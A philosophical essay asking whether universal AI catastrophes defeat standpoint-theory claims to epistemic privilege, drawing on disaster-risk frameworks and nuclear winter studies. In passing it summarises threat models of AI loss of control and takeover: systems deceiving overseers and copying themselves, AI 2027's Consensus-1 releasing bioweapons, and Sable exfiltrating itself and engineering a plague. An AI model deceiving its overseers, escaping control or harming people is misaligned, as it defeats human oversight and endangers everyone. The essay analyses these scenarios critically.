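# Whether Universal Catastrophic Risks Leave Any Room for Epistemic Privilege

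## What standpoint theory claims, and what makes a catastrophe universal

Standpoint theory is a family of views in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Its defenders hold that people's place in society affects what they can know, and that people with little power sometimes understand parts of social life better than the powerful do. Feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins developed the theory from the 1970s onward. Hartsock built on Hegel's account of how master and slave come to see their relation from different sides, and on Marx's account of class.

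Critics have recently applied standpoint theory to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. They object that a fairly narrow set of people decides which dangers the field takes seriously. One reply is that human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, would affect everyone, so no one's social position helps them understand it better. Whether this reply works depends on what standpoint theorists claim and on which catastrophes would affect everyone.

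### The theses

Tilton's *That's Above My Paygrade* (2024) starts with the example of a university philosophy department. Someone who wants to know whether the department is sexist will probably get a more accurate answer from a woman who works there than from one of the men. A white member of the department may happily report that it is free of racial prejudice, while a colleague of color disagrees. The women and the colleagues of color are better informants on these points because they are better placed to notice sexism and racism.

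Tilton sorts standpoint theorists' claims into four theses, though not every theorist accepts all of them. The situated knowledge thesis is that everyone's knowledge is partial and shaped by their history, concepts and values. This applies to the men in the department as well as the women, so the belief that there is no problem here is also situated. The inversion thesis is that marginalized people have an advantage as knowers in some respects. Philosophers often call this advantage epistemic privilege, meaning a better chance of knowing the truth about a particular matter because of one's social position. The achievement thesis is that people gain a standpoint through work, not simply by belonging to a group. The methodological imperative is advice to researchers to start at least some inquiry from the lives of marginalized people, because those lives offer resources for studying how society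 works.

A standpoint is therefore more than a social position. The woman in the department has her position from the day she joins. Suppose that over some years she and a few others compare notes and find that ideas get a hearing only once a man repeats them, and that complaints go to a close friend of the people complained about. They eventually work out an account of how the department runs, which is the sort of thing standpoint theorists mean by a standpoint. Tilton describes a standpoint as a critical awareness of the mechanisms that keep an oppressive order going. She uses the word "perspective" for what everyone has simply by living somewhere in society.

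Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply the same distinction to building AI systems, separating membership in a marginalized group from possession of a standpoint associated with it. A company that uses demographic categories to recruit people to label data or test a model gets members of the group, who may or may not have the insight it needs.

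### Why the privilege is not automatic

Tilton, citing the philosopher Alison Wylie, denies that standpoint theorists think marginalized people know better just because they are marginalized. She calls this common misreading the automatic privilege thesis and gives three reasons against it. It is implausible on its face, it doesn't explain how a social position would turn into knowledge, and some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideologies that hold them down, which could not happen if position guaranteed insight. For example, a woman may believe that women are simply worse at logic.

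Standpoint theorists disagree about whether marginalization is required for a standpoint. Sharon Crasnow writes that marginalization is "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for epistemic privilege. Collins holds that the angle of vision that grows out of Black women's shared experience is "unavailable to others". Harding explicitly denies that one must occupy a marginalized position to achieve the standpoint, although Tilton thinks Harding's writing often suggests the opposite.

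Tilton sides with Harding's explicit view and argues for it by considering what follows from rejecting it. If only people in a marginalized position can achieve the corresponding standpoint, and people without it face severe limits on what they can know, then socially dominant people face severe limits that they cannot escape however hard they try. Tilton calls this conclusion the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. Under this thesis only marginalized people can know better, whereas under automatic privilege all of them do.

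Tilton (2022), in the draft of *That's Above My Paygrade*, finds the idea implicit in an example by the philosopher Briana Toole. Two women, one Black and one white, watch the same news report about a man whom Black women have accused of rape. The Black viewer learns that he is guilty and the white viewer does not, and Toole attributes the difference to race. Tilton worries that if race itself explained the difference, the white viewer could never have known, whatever else she had read or heard.

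Tilton also thinks the thesis does harm because it gives powerful people an excuse. Her main example is Kate Manne's book *Down Girl*, which sets out to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place but concentrates on straight, white, cisgender women. Manne justified this focus by saying that, given her own privileged position, she would "inevitably" make a mess of anything wider. Tilton accepts that a dominant position brings real disadvantages, but she thinks effort can overcome them, so that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve Black feminist ones.

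The department case seems to favor Tilton. A man who reads the complaints, watches the meetings with some care and asks his colleagues can learn that the department is hostile, even if he does so later and with more trouble. The disagreement matters a lot for AI safety. If Crasnow and Collins are right, researchers from dominant groups who lack some insight can get it only by bringing in other people or deferring to them. If Tilton is right, they could also do the work themselves, and could fairly be criticized for not doing it.

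### Always about something

Epistemic privilege always concerns a particular matter. The woman in the department has an advantage in judging whether it is sexist, but her position gives her none in judging whether its roof needs repair or how to read Kant. Under the inversion thesis, the advantage holds only "in some critical respects", and the respects that standpoint theorists list are mostly social. Elizabeth Anderson, whose summary Tilton quotes, gives three classical ones: revealing basic regularities of society, showing that social arrangements could be otherwise, and representing the social world in relation to universal human interests.

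Fazelpour and Fleisher discuss a case from machine learning. Developers use examples labeled by human annotators to train software to detect abusive posts, and they often take the majority's label when annotators disagree. Some of the resulting systems wrongly flag posts in African American English as toxic at disproportionate rates. Annotators who know the dialect would be in a better position to tell banter from abuse, but a majority vote can discard their labels. Their knowledge of the dialect doesn't imply that they are better at estimating, for example, how much electricity the software uses.

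The question whether marginalized people have special insight into AI catastrophe is too broad to answer. It covers technical matters, such as whether a certain way of training produces systems that deceive their overseers, and social and political ones, such as whether a company under commercial pressure will keep its safety promises, or whom a government would protect in an emergency. A social position might help someone judge the company's promises without helping them judge the training method, and what could make it help is a further question.

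### Shaping a judgment and improving it

Quill Kukla, whom Tilton quotes in the draft, says most standpoint theorists claim that features of knowers can give them "not only different but better, more objective knowledge". The claim that this knowledge is different and the claim that it is better need separate evidence.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant each guess the average rent in their city. The landlord guesses too high because she thinks of her own apartments near the center and what other owners tell her. The tenant guesses too low because he thinks of the outlying block where he and his friends live. The city's rent register shows that they missed by the same margin, so their positions influenced their guesses without making either more accurate. Position can also make a judgment worse, as it does for the white department member who sees no prejudice because none is directed at him.

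Many social scientists now publish a positionality statement with their results, which acknowledges that their perspective is different without claiming that it is better. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) traces the notion of positionality, roughly where a researcher stands relative to the subject and the people under study, to feminist epistemology and standpoint theory. A sociologist who mentions that she grew up in the town she studies tells readers about something that may affect her findings, but they cannot tell from the statement alone whether the findings are better or worse for it. The paper also argues that large language models have a stance because of their embedded values and guardrails. One can accept this without supposing that a stance makes a model's answers any truer.

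People on both sides of the AI safety dispute can confuse the claim that position shapes estimates of risk with the claim that some positions give better insight into it. Suppose a survey showed that engineers in San Francisco put the chance of extinction from AI much higher than schoolteachers in Nairobi do. That would be good evidence that position shapes such estimates, but it would not show which group, if either, is right. Showing that would require a reason to think that one group has better evidence, reasons about it better, or has forecast comparable things more accurately. Equally, a researcher who shows that no group has special insight into extinction has not shown that position doesn't influence the field's own estimates.

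### Extinction, existential risk, global catastrophe, loss of control

Writers on AI danger use several terms for the worst outcomes, sometimes interchangeably, and the differences matter for whether an outcome is universal.

Human extinction is the simplest case, in which every human being dies and no later generations follow. Existential risk is a wider category. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into general use in the early 2000s, applied it to threats of extinction and to threats that would permanently and drastically cut short humanity's potential. Critics of this definition ask who decides what that potential is. A worldwide tyranny that could never fall would count, and so would a collapse from which civilization never recovered. People would go on living in both cases, and under the tyranny the rulers and their families might live very well.

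A global catastrophe can do terrible damage across the world and still leave people alive to deal with the aftermath. If a pandemic killed 99 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion, about 82 million people would remain, roughly the current population of Germany. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors and their descendants never rebuilt. The survivors would also be particular people, who had lived in certain places and had access to certain things.

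Loss of control concerns who directs events, and a definition of it need not mention deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that insults its users does not qualify, because its owner can switch it off.

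Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to come together for what they call active loss of control of AI. The systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving overseers or copying themselves to new machines. They would need a propensity to use those capabilities that way, either because somebody instructed them to or because training had left them with goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. And people would have to deploy them where they could do harm, for instance with control over a power grid or permission to move money. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away.

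Experts disagree about how bad an active loss of control could be. According to Bengio and colleagues, some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Researchers' scenarios also differ in how widely and quickly the effects would spread. Of the four notions, only extinction affects everyone by definition. Whether the other three affect everyone, and in the same way, depends on how the catastrophe unfolds.

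### Who works on AI safety

Recent figures on who works in AI safety are patchy, but they show why the question comes up. MATS (2026), a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, drew about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers gender and race but not nationality, counts 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people among applicants who gave their gender. Women made up 31 percent, up from 24 percent three cohorts earlier. Mentors passed 8.3 percent of the men and 7.0 percent of the women, a gap well within the margin of error, so most of the imbalance existed before selection began. *EA Survey 2024*, a survey of the effective altruism movement, from which many AI safety researchers come, found the movement's largest hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and about twice as many men as other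 respondents across regions. The contributor list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a rough guide to nationality. Over 30 countries and international organizations, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, nominated members of its advisory panel, but of the 31 writers who list an institution, 30 list one in Europe or North America. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI safety grew over six years from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the accepted papers in its sample, and that none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black or African-diaspora communities by name. That finding concerns subject matter, and a paper on the inner workings of a neural network may have no reason to mention any community.

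## The argument that a threat to everyone gives no one special insight

In spring 2026 *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argued for bringing in people from outside the field's circles. It describes a San Francisco protest against the race to build stronger AI, which drew a couple of hundred people at most, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First cited a saying of left-wing organizers, "center the most impacted", which means roughly that the people a problem hurts most should be central to the response. The article points out that many of those whom AI already hurts, such as content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, are almost absent from AI safety.

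A reader commenting on the Transformer article objected that the saying makes no sense for an extinction threat, because such a threat "maximally impacts everyone". The reader said the same of unemployment, since AI will take everyone's job whatever their race or sex. The point about jobs is weaker, because even if AI ends up doing all the work, some people will lose their jobs years before others. The article cites a UN finding that occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely to have high automation potential. The reader thinks such figures are ridiculous to anyone who takes superintelligence seriously.

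People have different reasons for wanting to center the most impacted, and the comment does not answer all of them. McCoy's reason is that these people will "fight the hardest". If extinction would hit everyone equally hard, no group has more cause to fight it than another, so the comment is a fair answer to McCoy about extinction. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for AI safety content creators, is concerned with knowledge. He grew up in India, and he asks the people now designing solutions on his behalf, "how do you know how I feel?" The reader wrote only about impact, so answering Singh would require adding that people equally threatened by a danger are equally able to understand it. With that addition, the comment becomes the universality argument, which holds that a threat to everyone alike gives no social position better insight into it.

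Effective altruists have had much the same dispute among themselves. One side holds that the field overlooks many threats because harm from AI falls mostly on poor and vulnerable people, who are scarce in the field and have little means of raising an alarm. The other side answers that nobody expects an AI takeover to hurt only the poor, and compares it to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would not help much. The first side replies that new technologies have usually done more harm to people lower in society, and that an AI with even slightly wrong goals would probably do the same, though it concedes this may not hold for extinction. Both sides could be right, since the first is thinking mostly of unfair sentencing software and its successors, and the second of human extinction.

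Defenders of universality also have a reply that does concern knowledge. If only the disadvantaged could see this danger, they say, a field with few disadvantaged members would have missed it and activists in poor communities would be giving many warnings that go unheard, but neither is true. A 2025 Seismic poll cited in the article fits this reply, since existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The reply counts against the view that marginalized people automatically recognize every danger, but standpoint theorists don't hold that view. It also treats worry as a sign of insight, though a group may worry very little about a catastrophe and still know a good deal about one of its causes.

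### Before AI

The idea is older than AI safety. In July 1955, in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They wrote as members of the species, setting aside nation and creed, and said "All, equally, are in peril". They also reported that they had not found experts' views on the danger to depend on politics or prejudice. The views depended only on how much each expert knew, and "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

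The signatories believed both in equal peril and in a kind of expertise that does not depend on social position. They presented the second belief as an observation, not a consequence of the first, and qualified it with "so far as our researches have revealed". Somebody could test it by comparing the estimates of experts from different countries and parties, but equal peril would not be evidence for or against it.

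The German sociologist Ulrich Beck is known for the formula "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, a chapter of his book *Risk Society* (1986), he accepted that many risks are concentrated among the poor, who live in cheap housing near factories, and that the rich can buy some safety. But he thought private ways of escaping risk were shrinking, and that a nuclear world war would affect rich and poor, north and south alike.

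Marx held that people's way of living shapes their thinking. Beck thought this true of class but reversed it for modern risks, where "consciousness determines being". A factory worker can learn a lot about exploitation by being exploited, but a mother whose milk contains traces of a pesticide can't taste or feel them and finds out only if a laboratory tests the milk. If living with a danger teaches people nothing about it, those more exposed to it have no advantage in understanding it.

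This is a better argument than the reader's comment, but on Beck's account some people are still much better placed than others to know about a danger that threatens everyone. He concluded that scientists, lawyers and the mass media, whose work defines what counts as a risk, gain important social and political positions.

Scholars of climate change have made similar arguments. In *Climate and Capital*, the historian Chakrabarty (2014) quotes Peter Newell and Matthew Paterson, who object to "the cosy language" that presents warming as a common threat to all humankind, because some countries cause most of it and others suffer most. Chakrabarty accepts that these are valid questions of justice. But he asks readers to imagine a fairer world with the same number of people, all living on cheap fossil fuel. The climate crisis would be worse there, since the poor would burn more than they do now.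 Warming depends on the quantity of greenhouse gas, whoever emits it. This point about the cause of warming holds even if the harm is very unequal. Someone could similarly argue that an AI system may escape its operators for technical reasons that have nothing to do with inequality. That would show which facts one needs to understand the danger, but not who is likely to have them.

### The argument in four steps

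Written out, the universality argument goes like this.

1. Human extinction, or a loss of control over AI, would strike everyone alike.
2. A social position gives people epistemic privilege about a danger only by exposing them to it differently from other people.
3. So no social position gives better insight into extinction or loss of control.
4. So the composition of the AI safety field makes no difference to what the field can know about them.

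The claim about insight follows from the two premises above. If privilege could come only from differences in exposure, and there were no such differences, there would be no privilege. The claim about the field's composition also depends on the assumption that a field's membership affects what it learns only when some members have epistemic privilege. People who make the argument rarely state this assumption.

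Whether a catastrophe would harm everyone equally depends on the catastrophe, and there is plenty of room for doubt. Even if it would, the argument still has to show that people who are equally exposed to a threat understand it equally well.

### Equal exposure, equal loss and equal insight

The claim that extinction affects everyone equally can mean any of three things. Equal exposure means that the catastrophe would strike everyone with the same likelihood, at the same time and in the same way. Equal loss means that everyone it strikes would lose the same amount. Equal insight means that everyone has an equally good chance of understanding the danger, apart from differences in training and effort.

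People who are equally exposed to a threat may not understand it equally well. If an airliner broke up in flight and killed all its passengers at once, all of them were equally exposed. Whether a passenger of twenty and a passenger of ninety lost the same amount is a separate and harder question. But if one passenger was a mechanic who had noticed a crack in the wing that morning, the mechanic understood the danger better than the others. Conversely, two geologists with the same education may understand an earthquake fault equally well although only one of them has a house on it.

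The phrase "maximally impacts everyone" suggests both equal exposure, because the catastrophe reaches every person, and equal loss, because it takes everything from each of them. Equal loss matters for McCoy's reason, because people who stand to lose more will presumably fight harder. The universality argument goes from equal exposure to equal insight, so it does not depend on equal loss.

Beck also warns against assuming equal exposure. When a German expert council reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", Beck compared this to saying that two men have eaten one apple each on average when one man has eaten both. Similarly, an AI catastrophe might kill nine in ten people in every country and count as a threat to all humanity, but that total would not show that everyone had faced the same chance of dying.

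### The stokers

Suppose a ship is in mid-ocean with no lifeboats. If it sinks, everyone aboard will drown within the same few minutes, and they will all lose equally much. Water is coming in through the hull behind the boilers, where only the stokers who shovel the coal can see it. The company hires the stokers from the poorest streets of the port, the passengers never meet them, and the officers seldom go below.

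Everyone on this ship is equally exposed, but the stokers are the most likely to know that it is going to sink. They have this advantage because of their social position, since the company sends men like them to work below the waterline. The premise that epistemic privilege comes only from differences in exposure is therefore false as it stands, because people can also gain an advantage from being near the cause of a danger that threatens everyone.

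If "exposure" means only exposure to the harm, the premise about privilege is false. A defender might reply that seeing the leak is also a kind of exposure. That would save the premise about privilege, but the first premise would then be much harder to believe. It would require everyone to have the same view of the causes beforehand, as well as to be struck by the catastrophe in the same way. This is close to what the argument was supposed to prove, so the argument would assume its conclusion.

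Another reply is that any passenger could walk down and look, which is true and fits Tilton's view that effort can make up for position. But epistemic privilege is only a better chance of knowing, and a passenger who has never been below and has no reason to suspect a leak is unlikely to know about it.

The example shows that one can't infer equal insight from equal exposure, but not that the poor know best about shipwrecks in general. The stokers can see water, but the ship's engineer, who has the drawings, may be the only person who can say whether the pumps will cope. The owner, who is at home and not exposed at all, may have the best information of all, because he may know that he skipped the last inspection. Whether any poorly paid or excluded group is near the causes of an AI catastrophe, as the stokers are near the leak, is a question of fact that the universality argument doesn't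 answer.

### Sudden and total extinction

The argument is strongest when it covers only sudden, total extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described something like this in a 2023 article that Transformer quotes. He wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects "every single member of the human species" to die shortly afterwards.

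The women in the philosophy department know about its sexism partly because their colleagues have treated them in a sexist way. Nobody has undergone extinction, and if it came all at once, there would be no early victims whose experience others could learn from. Beck similarly remarks that the effect of nuclear war exists only when it occurs, and that afterwards nothing exists any more. A more modest version of the argument is therefore that no one's social position gives them insight into sudden, total extinction through having suffered it. This seems right, and it has some value because critics who appeal to the experience of marginalized people often mean their experience of suffering.

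But the restated argument covers much less. It no longer applies to loss of control, which people could survive and which could happen slowly. It also does not apply to most scenarios of nuclear war, including the one the signatories of 1955 feared, in which death would be "sudden only for a minority" and a slow torture for the rest. Even a sudden catastrophe would follow months or years in which people designed a system, tested it, argued about the results and decided to release it. Anyone who wants to prevent the catastrophe needs to understand that period, and some people would see more of it than others, so the kind of advantage the stokers had is still possible.

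### If the argument succeeded

Even if someone repaired the argument and showed that no social position gives better insight into extinction, researchers still could not infer from this which risks to study.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied by asking "why focus on extinction in particular?" It accepts that extinction would be terrible but argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It lists as urgent a pandemic that was still going on, a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change, which has very likely already begun. This argument is compatible with the view that everyone understands extinction equally well.

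*Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (HOLO, 2023) quotes the philosopher Émile P. Torres, in a passage it marks as edited, granting that marginalized groups would lose along with everyone else if an AI killed everyone. But Torres thinks the elite care about extinction because it would reach them too, while smaller risks that harm marginalized people don't attract signatures like those on the open letter. If so, universality would explain why influential people work on one danger and neglect others. The claim about motive is hard to check, since a person could also sign because extinction would kill more people than anything else. The charge of neglect is easier to test, by comparing where money and researchers go. Torres also assumes that work on extinction takes resources from other problems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) are cautious about this and describe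 the conflict between people who work on present harms and people who worry about future risks as an apparent one.

The argument also does not answer the case for diversity based on varied methods. Suppose researchers look for dangerous flaws in AI systems with a method that misses one flaw in ten, always for the same reason, for instance because it examines a model's answers but never how people use them. A second team using the same method will miss the same flaws. If the second team instead uses a method that also misses one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, the two teams together will miss only about one in a hundred. This gain comes from the difference between the methods, since neither team has better insight and neither method is more accurate. So even if no one has special insight, it does not follow that the composition of the field does not matter.

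The example supports variety in methods. It supports variety in race, gender or nationality only to the extent that people from different backgrounds tend to bring different methods, which may be true but has to be shown. Ten researchers from ten countries who all took the same course might miss the same flaws.

### A reason for everyone

Another argument starts from the same idea, that extinction concerns everyone, and people often confuse the two. Its conclusion is that everyone has a reason to prevent extinction, whatever else they value. Someone who thinks art is the only thing worth living for ought to worry about extinction, because without people nobody will make paintings or look at them. The same goes for someone who cares most about friendship, justice, or the survival of a religion.

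*Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, by someone who works full-time on AI safety, is a practical version of this. The post argues that if the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within one's lifetime is at least 1 percent, preventing it clearly matters "under most reasonable moral views", so people needn't first be persuaded to care about distant generations. This is plausible because, if the catastrophe were extinction, a 1 percent chance of it would amount to about 82 million expected deaths. Some people would still disagree, such as those who think that life is bad on the whole, or that their duties to family and neighbors outweigh any number of strangers. The conclusion also depends on the 1 percent estimate, which many people dispute.

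This common-cause argument is about reasons to act, not who knows what. It doesn't require equal exposure, because a person in a safe bunker who loved art would still have a reason to save the artists outside. It also doesn't support the universality argument. Everyone aboard the leaking ship wants it to stay afloat, which gives a passenger a good reason to go below and ask the stokers what they can see.

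People who share a reason to prevent a catastrophe can still disagree about how to do it. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 called on humanity to renounce war and urged readers to remember their humanity and forget the rest, but two of its signatories attached reservations. Frédéric Joliot-Curie specified that all nations must agree to any limits on their sovereignty and that the limits must serve everyone's interests. Hermann Muller accepted a general reduction of armaments only if it was balanced on all sides.

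## Would a catastrophe reach everyone in the same way?

The universality argument starts from the premise that everyone is equally exposed, which combines several claims. When a river floods a town, residents can differ in whether the water reaches them, when it does, how it harms them, and what protection they have. A man in a basement apartment may drown on the first night. His neighbor on the fourth floor stays dry but falls ill a week later because the flood has fouled the drinking water. A woman with a car and a sister in the hills may lose only a carpet. It is true that the flood will hit the whole town, but none of them could tell from that what to expect.

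People can be equal in one of these respects and unequal in another. If the bad water eventually made everyone ill, the flood would harm all the residents, but some sooner than others. Protection mostly works through the other three, since someone with a car can avoid the flood or at least delay its effects on them.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers treat a risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, a framework that Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) applied to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability means weaknesses in human systems that make people more likely to succumb to the hazard, such as buildings that fall down or a public that distrusts its officials. Liu and colleagues sum up the difference by calling a hazard "what kills us" and a vulnerability "how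 we die". The third factor, exposure, is where the two meet, which for an earthquake depends on whether the weak buildings stand in an earthquake zone.

An invented example shows how multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability can give two people different risks. Suppose two women live in a city with a 10 percent chance of a large earthquake in the next decade, and both are at home half the time. One has a brick house, where the earthquake would kill 30 percent of the people inside. The other has a reinforced concrete house, where it would kill 1 percent. The chance that the earthquake kills the first woman at home is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent, and for the second it is 0.05 percent. The hazard and exposure are the same for both, but the first woman's risk is thirty times as high because her house is more vulnerable.

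So the universality argument needs equal vulnerability as well as equal exposure in the disaster researchers' sense. Some hazards would make everyone equally vulnerable, whatever house they lived in. Liu and colleagues allow an exception for hazards so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this part of space unlivable. In the formula, exposure and vulnerability would then equal 1 for everybody, leaving only the hazard.

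Liu and colleagues think that researchers have paid too much attention to dangers of this kind. Slower collapses, in which modest shocks bring down fragile societies, would be just as deadly in the end, they argue, and are potentially more likely. They call these boring apocalypses. They base the claim about likelihood on histories of fallen civilizations rather than on an estimate, so it is suggestive at best. Others have taken up the approach. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 United Nations report looks for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

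Liu and colleagues ask what could bring down humanity as a whole, not who would be harmed first, and the vulnerabilities they list have mixed implications for equality. Some are widely shared. Much of the world depends on a few staple crops, and computers everywhere contain chips with the same security flaws, so a crop disease or a cyberattack could reach every continent. But a family that spends half its income on grain would feel the crop disease long before a family that spends a twentieth. Liu and colleagues also say that growing global inequality increases exposure.

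### How everyone dies in AI 2027

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A weapon is unlikely to strike everyone alike, at least at first, because most people who build weapons have particular enemies in mind. Loss of control looks more promising for the universality argument, because a machine that doesn't care about people has no reason to favor some of them.

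In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe such a case month by month. They aim for accuracy but present the scenario as one of many possible futures. In the "race" ending, the United States and China hurry ahead with AI systems whose goals nobody has managed to set properly. In 2029 the two countries' systems arrange to hand over to a single successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve them. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently until almost everyone is carrying them, and then a chemical spray sets them off. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

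Exposure in this scenario is about as equal as a detailed story allows. Everyone dies, nearly all by the same means and most at nearly the same time. Protection only delays death, and it isn't limited to the rich. A bunker costs money, but an ordinary sailor is on a submarine because the navy sent him there.

People are affected less evenly in the two years before the deaths. In 2028 people lose their jobs to AI, but governments support them well enough that they don't mind. By 2029 early investors in the robot factories are trillionaires. In early 2030 the factories run out of room, and for about three months Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention the people who live there. Presumably a herder on the steppe would lose his land while a banker in Zurich was still benefiting from the new medicines. The banker might then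 be infected first, because Consensus-1 starts in the cities.

An even spread of deaths also depends on nobody having a defense that works. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes that assumption. He thinks that if both sides had advanced AI, death by biological weapon would be far from certain. One idea in the debate is to give individuals AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that in the race ending of AI 2027 people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

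The two men's disagreement bears on equality, though neither was discussing it. If nobody can make a loyal AI, rich and poor are equally helpless. If somebody can, it will cost money or need good hardware, and some people will get it earlier or get a better one. Anyone who thinks defense is possible should therefore expect unequal exposure, unless the defense is so good that it protects everyone or so cheap that everyone has it.

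### The slower story of Sable

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, forecast more bluntly that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) quotes the line in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The story in the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes place over years.

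SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the book's story of an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself from the company that made it. Sable wants to weaken human control but still needs some people to keep its machines running, so it looks for a virus that will let it choose whom to save. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco. It causes something like a mild cold and then, about a month later, twelve types of cancer. Existing drugs work against eight of the twelve, but those drugs are in short supply. A smaller version of Sable can propose a cure for a patient after working on that patient's genome for an hour. Six months after the outbreak a tenth of humanity is dead, and a year later the cancers return. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by the makers of a video based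 on the story, also describes several waves of the plague.

Exposure in this story is unequal in almost every respect. People around San Francisco catch the virus early, and the dead include a disproportionate number of AI researchers who had gone to a conference there. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the book, calls AI researchers the first people Sable targets. Either way, the early victims are mostly well paid. Survival then depends on treatment, which takes time. If ten million machines each worked out one cure an hour, cures for 8.2 billion people would take 820 hours, or about 34 days. Since the cancers appear a month after infection, a person's place in line would matter a great deal.

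Everyone who survives the plague dies later. Three years after its escape, Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent and begins rebuilding the planet. The oceans boil, and anyone who survives the heat dies when crops fail or when solar panels around the sun cut off the light. Everyone in the story therefore dies, but some die years later than others and in different ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly object to anyone who draws general conclusions from this, because they present only the ending as a prediction. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, that they were trying to depict "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and that Sable might just as well have reached superintelligence almost at once. In that case, the story would have no plague. The details are poor evidence that extinction would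 come in stages, but they do show that two people who are unusually confident of extinction don't think it has to be sudden.

Kraus finds it implausible that a plague could go on for years without anybody suspecting an AI, and he thinks that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories could stop a system like Sable at several points. If he is right, the most likely result of an attempted takeover may be a partial catastrophe. If somebody had caught Sable after the first wave, 800 million people would have died, and the losses would have been uneven, depending on where the virus arrived and who got medicine in time.

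### Nuclear winter

Modern estimates suggest that the effects of nuclear war would be far from uniform, although Beck and other defenders of universality use it as their comparison. Smoke from burning cities can carry soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years, cooling the surface and causing harvests to fail. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled six possible wars, from a small one between India and Pakistan to one between Russia and the United States with its allies. They ran the resulting weather through models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how much food each country would have if international trade stopped.

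In the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues model, explosions and fires kill about 360 million people, and more than 5 billion have no food by the end of the second year. In the smallest, about 27 million die directly and about 255 million have no food. These totals are uncertain because other modelers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. But if Xia and colleagues are roughly right, most victims would never see an explosion and would die slowly, as the signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto feared in 1955.

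The famine would be far worse in some countries than in others. Crops would fail most completely in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the nuclear powers are. Australia would fare best because it grows a lot of wheat for a small population, and New Zealand would also do comparatively well. Xia and colleagues expected both to face an influx of refugees. The danger wouldn't follow the usual pattern of wealth and power, so a surgeon in Toronto would be at greater risk than a shearer in New South Wales. Poor countries that import their grain would also suffer badly, in their case because trade would end.

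Xia and colleagues calculated how many people in each country the remaining food could keep alive if each survivor received just enough, about 1,900 calories a day. Their model doesn't specify who would get that food. Whether the survivors would be soldiers, farmers, officials or people with stored food would depend on who controlled the supply, and social position would very likely affect that.

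High death tolls can also hide inequality. Suppose a war and the famine after it killed 99 percent of humanity, and every survivor came from the richest tenth. The richest tenth would have had a one in ten chance of living and everyone else no chance, even though their death rates, 90 percent and 100 percent, look similar. In general, if a share *s* of humanity survives, a group that makes up a share *g* could have a survival rate as high as *s*/*g*, as long as *s* is smaller than *g*. Only a catastrophe that kills everyone guarantees the same survival rate for every group.

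### The great equalizer

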